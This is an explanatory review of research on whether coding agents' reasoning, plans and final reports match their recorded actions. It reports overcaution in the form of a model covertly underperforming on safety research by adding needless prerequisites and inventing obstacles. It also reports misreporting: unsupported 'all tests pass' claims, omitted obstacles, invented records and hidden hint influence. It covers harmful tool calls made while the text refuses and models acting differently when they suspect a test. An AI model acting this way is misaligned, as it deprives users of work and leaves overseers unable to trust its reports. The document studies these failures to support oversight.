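If 68% is the chance that a mistake leaves a sign in the reasoning, using it in place of the invented 80% in the first link of the chain lowers the chance of a catch from 25% to about 21%, with the other invented figures unchanged. Even someone who read everything and recognised every key claim would miss about a third of these bad patches. They would also miss part of the problem in many others. In the 127 runs with a key claim, fixing the linked defects accounted for an average of only 40.1% of the lines the researchers had to change.

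The true share of mistakes that leave some sign could be higher than 68%, because the study excludes claims about the agent's own edits. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had written "`solr_update` is now in the new file", that false sentence wouldn't have counted, even though a reader could have caught the mistake by comparing it with the diff.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated such a comparison in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. Their system, RETRACE, uses the run to infer what the agent meant to do. It also uses the patch and its context, but not the original request, to infer what problem the patch seems to solve. If the two accounts don't fit each other or the request, the system tells the agent what to revise. On 500 tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 56.2% to 63.2%. Asking the same agent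 to review its own patch against the request lowered the rate slightly, to 54.8%. Some of RETRACE's gain may come from catching gaps in the reasoning rather than editing slips, because it looks for both.

### Other models, other tasks and hidden reasoning

Wang and colleagues studied four open-weight models in one harness, and only on tasks where all four finished normally and submitted a patch. SWE-bench Pro also describes the required behaviour in detail, so developers who give an agent a one-line request may see more misread requirements than the 5.5% error rate suggests.

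The broad pattern appears in other systems. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on general command-line tasks, using commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and running each model in three harnesses. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of a decisive mistake, at 30.7%, and neglecting a stated requirement caused another 14.9%. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant that a program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory, and created it in the wrong place.

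These were 2025 models, and Zhao and colleagues assigned one main cause to each failure without checking every claim. Their results support the finding that false beliefs often ruin an agent's work, but can't show whether newer commercial models write as many harmless false claims as the DeepSeek and Qwen models did, or whether one in 26 is a typical ratio.

Most users of commercial agents couldn't repeat the exercise, because they see at most a summary of the reasoning. A summary of a few lines would leave out most of the 191 claims in an average run. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would include the claim that led to the defect.

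## Does the agent do what its reasoning says?

Coding agents nearly always take the step they have just described, so a reader can use the reasoning to predict the next step. In experiments on small open-weight models, swapping in different reasoning changed what the agent did, which suggests that the reasoning helps cause the action. But the reasoning often omits things that influenced the agent, so it may not fully explain why the agent took a step.

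A step is consistent if the action matches the reasoning just before it, which anyone with the trace can check. In step 4 of the shipping example, the agent wrote that the comparison left out orders of exactly €50, then changed `>` to `>=`. The step was consistent even though it left the invoices wrong. It is harder to establish whether this reasoning caused the edit. The model might have settled on `>=` as soon as it read `if total > 50`, then written an explanation to match. The trace would look the same either way, so researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

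### How often the action departs from the text

Bouzenia and Pradel checked by hand whether each agent's actions fit its stated thoughts in 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents. They found mismatches in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands's and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's. Mismatches were more common in failed runs. For RepairAgent, 12 of the 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of the 10 successful runs.

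Part of that difference comes from run length. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful runs 22, so the failed runs had more chances to include a mismatch. At the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per step, about 27% of 40-step runs would contain at least one mismatch, but 40% of the failed runs did. The study can't show whether the extra mismatches caused failures or whether hard bugs caused both.

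In one RepairAgent run on the bug Compress_13, the agent wrote at step 5, "The fix was successful, and all test cases passed." It then tried to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one. At step 6 it wrote, "The previous fixes did not work, and the bug is still present." The agent may have blamed its earlier fix for the failure of the empty one. The run continued to step 38, although a correct patch was already available. Someone reading only the agent's text would have seen two contradictory reports one step apart, and would have needed the recorded patches to work out what had happened.

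RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and newer reasoning models seem better at acting on their own judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that they needed an outside tool with whether they called one. On tasks that always required a tool, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed one but didn't call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than judging wrongly that it didn't need a tool but calling one anyway. For the reasoning version, the difference was only 1.96 points.

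Some models write one thing and do another. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use tools, includes 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while its text refused or objected. The rate was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so the test couldn't measure a mismatch for them. Because the test covers unsafe behaviour, its rates don't apply to ordinary bug fixes. But it shows that an auditor who reads only the text could see a refusal and never learn that the harmful call went ahead.

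A mismatch can also be accidental. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that tried to write the name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` but kept producing `UseFieldNameByDefault`. The model noticed the error and complained about it. Anthropic estimated that this kind of conflict occurs in about one transcript in 10,000. The missing `solr_update` function in Wang and colleagues' study was also an accident, but the agent never noticed it.

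### Mismatches that come from the measurement

Researchers can also find false mismatches by misreading the agent's decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared each model's stated decision with its actual move. A program first extracted the decision from the model's free text by searching for phrases such as "should raise" and taking the last match. Claude Haiku 4.5 then appeared to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. When the program instead read the decision from a labelled line that the models had to write, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

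The models' reasoning contained several possible moves, and the program often picked a rejected one. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. A developer who skims an agent's reasoning could likewise read "I could rewrite the test" as a plan when the next sentence rules it out.

The labelled line is an easy test, though, because the model writes it just before the move, in the same response. The two will usually agree even if the earlier reasoning supports a different move. To look for that problem, Wang had Haiku write out its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify a call, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the minimum at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the minimum by more than 0.05, but it decided to call.

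Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times in 1,928 decisions, and all but one of these errors were too cautious. In a later run, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's diagnosable errors, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

An agent can do exactly what it decided even when the decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. In a coding run, it might write that two files contain the faulty rule, conclude that it should edit `shipping.py`, and edit only that file. A reader who compared only the conclusion with the edit would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, they would have to notice that the conclusion left out one of the files.

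### Swapping the agent's reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested cause by giving an agent reasoning written for a different situation. The agent worked in a small file system with three log files and a report. Its job was to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. The prompt contained the history of the run, including whether each file had started out locked. The main test went as follows:

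1. The researchers made two copies of a prompt that were identical except that one log file was locked in one copy and unlocked in the other.
2. The model wrote its reasoning separately for each copy.
3. The researchers put the reasoning for the unlocked file into the prompt with the locked file, and the reverse.
4. The model issued its next command, and the researchers recorded whether it moved the file.

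If the reasoning only explained a decision made elsewhere, the swap would have little effect, because the model could still read in the history that the file was locked. If the action depended on the reasoning, the model would move the locked file.

| State of the file | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B moved it (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved it (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
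| Unlocked | Its own, for the unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Its own, for the locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Swapped in from the unlocked copy | 43 | 41 |

Neither model moved a locked file when it used its own reasoning, but with the swapped reasoning, one did so in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. This was about as often as they moved a file that really was unlocked when given the same reasoning (45 and 41 pairs). With the reasoning held fixed, changing the file's state in the history altered whether the model moved it in at most two pairs.

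The models differed more when the lock changed during the run. The prompt said that a file's lock had flipped but didn't give its new state, so the model had to work that out. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 12 of 303 pairs, up from 7. But Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in this version even when its own reasoning was for an unlocked file (12 pairs), so swapping in that reasoning was unlikely to make it move the locked file often.

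Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots didn't reproduce the benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a related test, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. Giving it an accurate table of every file's state instead of reasoning reduced the rate only to 32%, because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. It also needed the reasoning that connected those facts to a command.

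When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock in a finished piece of reasoning, leaving its plan the same, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to follow the plan and conclusions more than any one stated fact. In Wang and colleagues' study, explaining one false claim usually led the agent to repair its patch, but those agents received the explanation in a new message and could think again.

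Old reasoning can also mislead the agent after the situation changes. In 75 cases, a file became locked after Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that it was unlocked. The model moved the file anyway in 31 of those cases when it didn't reason again, and in 21 when it did. In all 21, it wrongly concluded in its new reasoning that the file was unlocked, so a reader could have seen the mistake that led to the move.

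*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar result in simple grid worlds, where agents' actions followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions. But the effect isn't universal. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that models' responses to edits in their intermediate steps depended on the direction of the edit and on whether the original input offered another way to reach the answer. A coding agent usually has another way, since it can reread the code or run a test. A model that can solve the problem without writing any steps may not need the text at all.

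The swap test is also narrow in scope. It covers two small models from one developer in a toy file system, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could catch mistakes by reading the reasoning. Most importantly, it shows that the reasoning can steer the action, but not that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the model, including whatever shaped the reasoning itself.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

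To test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often invented false justifications for the wrong answers, according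 to Exame (2026), a Brazilian news outlet.

Both models are old now, and newer ones vary widely. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. This is a problem for users of commercial coding agents, who can't see the raw reasoning, where most of the acknowledgements would be.

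The rates also depend heavily on who is counting. DeepSeek R1 alone has received at least five different scores:

| Test | How the researchers judged the reasoning | DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | A Claude Sonnet model as judge | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | Whether the model described the hint's influence | 59% |
| Young, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
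| Young, 2026 | Search for set phrases | 91.6% |
| Young, 2026 | Search for set phrases, then a panel of three models | 94.8% |

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used its own set-up, so some of the variation comes from different prompts, hints and model versions. But the last three scores come from the same 1,193 responses, which *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored in three ways. The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 by the method that gave the highest scores, and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring.

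Much of the disagreement was about whether a passing mention counts. The phrase search accepted any explicit reference to the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer. For hints that gave someone's opinion, the most generous method counted 97.3% of responses as acknowledgements and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A passing mention might be useful to someone looking for a suspicious influence, but finding out why the agent made a choice requires the stricter standard.

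### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; later published at the 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics conference) that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful. A model's computation is spread across many parts, and any account of it in ordinary language has to leave things out. On this view, reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete but still reflect how the model reached its answer.

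They tested this on cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. First they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. Gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, though two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly increased how often these models mentioned it.

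Their most useful test measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning:

indirect effect = average of [p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

Here x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without seeing the hint, cₕ is the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it, and p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Suppose p is 0.10 with c and 0.40 with cₕ. Both cases use the same question without the hint, so the difference of 0.30 must come from the reasoning. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a real indirect effect in all three of their main models on every task.

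The evidence is limited because the main models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions. The model used to detect mentions of a hint in the reasoning also found only 31% of them. However, the results held when the researchers kept only cases with no hint words in the text.

This is a good answer to the claim that reasoning has no effect on what an agent does, but it is little help to someone supervising one. A developer normally reads one run, not 16, and can't object to an influence that the text doesn't mention. If anything, the mediation result makes the problem harder, because a hint can change the reasoning and still leave it looking like an ordinary argument.

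### Necessary reasoning can still be incomplete

One hope is that omissions occur mainly on easy questions, where a model can answer without reasoning and then make up an explanation. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records.

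They removed one entry at a time from each record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. This gives a minimum estimate of the entry's influence:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the entry and p₀ is the rate without it. If the model was right 50% of the time with the entry and 40% without it, the entry influenced at least 20% of the correct answers, so the reasoning should cite the entry as a factor in at least 20% of them. The researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning.

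For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never named either one as a factor. Sometimes it repeated the entry while listing the patient's details, but the researchers only counted cases where the model used the entry in its argument.

The model may have needed the reasoning for most of the problem and added the influence of sex only at the end. To check, the researchers took reasoning written without the entry and cut it off once the model had settled on an answer. They then put the entry back into the record and asked for a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, as it did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, even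 though the reasoning didn't mention the entry.

Something similar could happen in the shipping example if a comment in `shipping.py` described `shipping_cost` as "the shop's shipping rule". That wording might make the agent less likely to look for other copies of the rule, but its reasoning might never mention the comment. A developer would then read a sensible argument for editing one line and see nothing wrong with it.

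These experiments don't show how often that happens in coding. The largest model that Bürger and colleagues tested had 31 billion parameters, and diagnosing a patient differs from fixing a bug over many steps. They suspect that an influence becomes visible when the model has to work on it for several consecutive steps. An agent that spends a page deciding whether invoices share the shipping rule will probably write about invoices, but a slight influence from a comment or file name is easier to miss.

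Most of the evidence on commercial models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 often suspected it was being tested, or considered how its work would be graded, but didn't always say so in its reasoning. Both findings can be true, since reasoning can predict what a model will do and still omit part of why. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that reading the reasoning can't reveal thoughts that were never written down, and that the evaluators were largely models from the same family. Ordinary customers can't settle the matter with a swap test, because the reasoning is encrypted and they can neither read nor replace it.

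### What a stated reason can tell a supervisor

An agent's stated reasoning is good evidence of what it will do next. If the agent writes that it plans to edit a test, the developer should expect that edit and stop the agent if the edit isn't allowed. The developer can do this without knowing whether the agent has stated all its motives, and can correct a false belief that supports the plan in the same way. Correcting the belief before the edit has a fair chance of changing what the agent does, particularly if the agent reasons again afterwards.

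If the reasoning doesn't mention a comment, a hint or an expected test result, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence the agent. A mismatch between the reasoning and the action also doesn't prove that the agent is hiding something. The agent may have made a mistake or changed its plan, or, in a commercial product, another model may have summarized the reasoning inaccurately.

The action log settles a different set of questions:

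| Text from the agent | What a supervisor may infer | What the action log settles |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll rerun the tests." | The agent will probably run them next. | Whether it ran them, which ones, and the results |
| "`invoice.py` calls `shipping_cost`." | The plan may depend on this belief. | Whether the agent had opened `invoice.py` |
| "I won't touch the test files." | The agent probably intends to leave them alone. | Whether any tool call edited one |
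| "I chose the smaller change because it's safer." | Safety may be one reason among several. | Which change it made, but not why |

In the shipping run, the log shows that the agent never opened `invoice.py`, but the developer has to read the file to find out whether the claim about it is true.

Neither the log nor the reasoning text can fully show why the agent made a choice. A developer who suspects that a comment misled the agent could delete it and rerun the task from the same starting point. One changed result wouldn't prove much, because the same model can act differently on two identical runs. Bürger and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 reasoning texts for each condition to get reliable estimates. For a one-line shipping fix, reading `invoice.py` would be much quicker than running the task many times.

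## Do the agent's plans and final reports match its recorded actions?

An agent's plans and final reports match its recorded actions only loosely. Coding agents nearly always take the step they have just announced, but over a whole run they drop about a quarter of the steps they planned. Their final reports mention about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine steps does no harm, but OpenAI has found that its models also leave out things a user would want to know, such as an obstacle that stopped the work.

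### Three records of one run

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' plans, action logs and self-reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of them come from Claude Code. Because the model doesn't write the action logs, they can be used to check its plans and self-reports.

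Only 670 sessions (11.5%) in the collection contain any thinking text, and the median passage is 40 characters long, about the length of "I'll run the tests to see what fails." Claude Code's default settings probably explain much of the shortage. The researchers therefore took most plans from the agents' commentary and the task lists some agents keep. Their results concern text that developers can normally see, so they can't be used to tell whether the hidden reasoning matched the work any better than that text did.

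To compare the agent's text with its tool calls, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the planned steps in each passage and the claims in each self-report. A program then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, including READ (opening or searching files), WRITE (creating or editing them) and EXECUTE (running commands or tests). The researchers checked 50 passages by hand and found that 81% of the planned steps Haiku listed were in the text. In 41 of the passages, Haiku had listed every clearly stated intention.

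### How far the work departs from the plan

Divergence measures how much of the plan is missing from the log:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the list of planned steps, |P| is its length, and L is the action log. LCS stands for longest common subsequence, which here means the largest number of steps that appear in both lists in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

In the shipping example, the agent planned to reproduce the failure, correct the price rule and rerun the tests, which is written as EXECUTE, WRITE, EXECUTE. Its logged actions were EXECUTE, READ, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. All three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1 − 3/3 = 0. If the agent had skipped the last test run, only two steps would match, and the divergence would be 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

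The median was also 0.33 across the study's 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log. Agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

A departure from the plan isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent should change its plan when it discovers the plan won't work. And the shipping run gets a perfect 0 even though the invoices are still wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between divergence and whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Their estimated odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, but the margin of error (0.74 to 1.35) allows for a modest effect in either direction.

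Another limitation is that the measure compares types of action, not files, so an agent that planned to edit `invoice.py` but edited `shipping.py` instead would appear to have kept to its plan. The measure can also make an agent appear to have departed from a plan it followed. In one session, text searches that the agent ran from the command line counted as EXECUTE, so an agent that planned a search and ran it that way could appear to have skipped a planned READ.

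It isn't always clear what "the plan" was, either. In 535 sessions, the agent had both a task list and a plan in its commentary, and the two agreed poorly, with an average agreement score of 0.275 out of 1. Agents tend to write the task list early and base it on the user's request. The commentary comes later, after the agent has read some code, and covers only the next few steps. The study pooled the two, and using either one alone would have given different figures.

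### What the final report leaves out

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report never refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

Suppose a longer version of the shipping job has a log of 22 actions, and the agent reports, "I corrected the rule in `shipping.py` and ran the tests." The report mentions two of the 22 actions, so omission is 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91.

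That is close to the real average. Across 5,115 sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one in eleven actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Much of this gap comes from how the study counted matches. It matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. Even "I edited five files" would count as a reference to only one edit. To score well, a report would have to be nearly as long as the log, which is too long for a useful summary.

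The formula also gives every action the same weight. In the 22-action example, omission is 0.91 whether the 20 unreported actions were all file reads or included an edit to the failing test. Leaving out the reads isn't deception, but leaving out the test edit would hide something a reviewer needs to know. A figure covering only the actions that matter would be more useful. The sessions included 1,148 hard-to-undo commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, or about one for every five sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no separate figure for how often the reports mentioned them.

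They also tested how much of the log a reader could work out from the report. The reader was Haiku again, not a person. It saw only the report and listed the types of action that the text implied, with instructions not to pad the list with likely guesses. The researchers scored each list against the log:

F₁ = 2 × (correct items) / (items listed + actions in the log)

The mean score was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. The share of actions recovered may be smaller, because the score also rewards readers for avoiding wrong items. A reader who listed seven items for a 59-action log, all correct, would score 0.21 but recover only 12% of the actions.

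Developers can't infer much from a short final report, since agents write similar ones when the work goes well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The reader's score was also unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan.

### Reports that resemble the plan

When an agent abandons part of its plan, its report may describe the planned work instead of the actual work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call this narrative repair, and measure it by comparing how well the report fits each of the other records:

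repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the sequence of actions the report implies. Suppose the shipping agent skips its last test run but reports, "I reproduced the failure, corrected the rule and reran the tests." All three reported actions are in the plan and two are in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If the report left out the tests, both remaining actions would be in the plan and the log, so repair would be 0.

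In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, an action log and a final report, the median repair score was exactly 0. The score was positive, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the log, in 38.7% of sessions, so reports didn't generally favor the plan. But the score rose with the divergence between the plan and the actions (correlation 0.55). When agents followed their plans exactly, the median score was negative, so the reports fitted the log better. In the sessions with the most divergence, the reports looked more like the abandoned plan.

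Part of that pattern follows from the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|. This ceiling rises as the agent departs further from its plan, so divergence and repair would probably rise together somewhat even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of all three records, but those controls don't remove the constraint.

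The ceiling allows high scores but doesn't cause them. The reports from the most divergent sessions did resemble the plan more than the log, but we can't tell from the correlation how much of this came from agents drifting back to their plans. A positive score also doesn't prove that a report was false, because it compares only the types of action and their order. The researchers suggest that training may favour a coherent story, or that a model may use its plan as an outline when it summarises. Either would be a good reason to check a report that lists every planned step as done.

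### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count claims that the log didn't support. Fixed rules settled 45.2% of the claims, mostly by looking for a named file or command, and a model judged nearly all the rest. The researchers then judged 99 of the claims the model had judged, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on only 55. Agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

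Because the measure failed this check, the researchers draw no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. They can't estimate a rate from their own verdicts on the 99 claims either, because that sample doesn't represent agents' claims in general. It contained only claims that the rules couldn't settle, and the researchers drew it by verdict category.

In the sample, one agent reported "All tests pass" although the only commands in its log were text searches of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. Some claims gave a number, such as 39 modified files, that nothing in the session could confirm.

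Unsupported claims can still be true. The first agent's tests might have passed if it had run them, and it may have predicted that they would. But the developer would have no evidence for the claim.

Claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", made up 32.0% of all claims in the reports. To check one, a developer has to find the action that would have established the outcome, often a test run after the last edit. In the shipping example, the closing message contains two such claims. The log supports "All 12 tests pass" but not the claim that invoices now ship free, since the agent never opened or tested `invoice.py`. A developer who looked for the evidence behind each claim could find the bug without seeing any of the agent's reasoning.

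### Poor work that the agent doesn't mention

A report can describe every action accurately and still hide that the agent did less than it could have. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described this behaviour in its GPT-6 Astra model. According to OpenAI passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff had noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

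IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI tested for the problem. Researchers made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They scored the work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

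OpenAI could read the model's raw chain of thought, so it could check whether the reasoning gave the behaviour away. It removed more and more of the runs with visible signs of reluctance and measured the gap in those that remained:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
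| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back, so someone who searched the full reasoning for a decision to underperform would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI's monitors failed to detect the problem in most of the sessions that staff had complained about.

Brief ethical doubts were a better sign, but they were also common. In employees' everyday use of Codex, they appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on safety tasks. A stated decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. On safety work, doubts were therefore roughly 30 times as common as stated decisions, although OpenAI notes that the true number of poor runs may be higher.

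In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export some data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. The researcher could have found the omission by opening the exported file, but not by reading the summary.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives the model never wrote down. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, and the gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful. These figures don't transfer to ordinary programming, because some of the research tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, could raise ethical doubts that a shipping rule is unlikely to raise.

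### Obstacles missing from the report

Unreported obstacles are a more everyday problem, because any coding job can run into a missing file or a broken tool. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In two tests, the models in the next release failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

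OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacles they left out. Developers who run the same models in other software may need to instruct the agent themselves, for example to list what blocked it and what it left unfinished.

Test results may not match how often this happens in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models can behave differently, and sometimes worse, when they recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, some models often reasoned about being evaluated, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

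The action log can expose many unreported obstacles, because a failed command normally returns an error. If the shipping agent tried to open `invoice.py` and the file was missing, the log would contain the failed attempt even if the closing message didn't mention it. OpenAI's audits also found models inventing replacement records without telling the user, which is harder to spot. The log might show that the agent wrote a file, but the reader would have to compare the file with the original data to know that the records were fake.

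## Do developers read the traces, and how do they find mistakes in practice?

Most developers don't read an agent's reasoning closely, and many don't read it at all. They find mistakes mainly by reading the diff, running the tests and trying out the result. Some follow the reasoning as it appears, usually to steer the agent.

### How long the reasoning takes to read

Reading all of it would take a long time. In Wang and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 12,200 tokens of reasoning per task and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 46,200. A common rule of thumb puts a token of English at 0.75 words, and 240 words a minute is a normal speed for reading prose, so:

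reading time in minutes = tokens × 0.75 / 240

| Model | Reasoning tokens per task | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 8,900 | 6,700 | 28 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12,200 | 9,100 | 38 minutes |
| Qwen3.8 | 31,900 | 23,900 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46,200 | 34,600 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Both assumptions are rough. File paths and variable names use more tokens per word than prose does, which would shorten the reading times, but people read technical text more slowly. The times also don't include time for checking. At one minute per claim, checking the 191 claims in an average run would take more than three hours.

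These figures are for raw reasoning. The summaries that commercial agents show take far less time to read.

A reader with a few minutes should probably start near the beginning. Checkable claims make up 29.3% of the text in the second tenth of a run but 11.9% in the last tenth. The end is still worth reading for whoever set the task, because about half of the claim text there concerns the requirements.

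Reading a trace live is even harder. A reading speed of 240 words a minute is about five tokens a second, and current models write much faster than that. Readers can catch up while the agent waits for a command to finish, but otherwise they have to skim.

### What developers do instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found four forms of oversight:

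- Setting limits before the task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Planning the work with the agent and splitting it into small pieces.
- Watching the agent while it runs.
- Reviewing the work afterwards.

Most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed problems from indirect signs instead, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect that participants paid little attention to the reasoning because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly enough for them to wait for the result.

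Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Participants found the agent's code slow to review because they hadn't written it. After each correction they had to review all of it again, since the agent might have changed something else.

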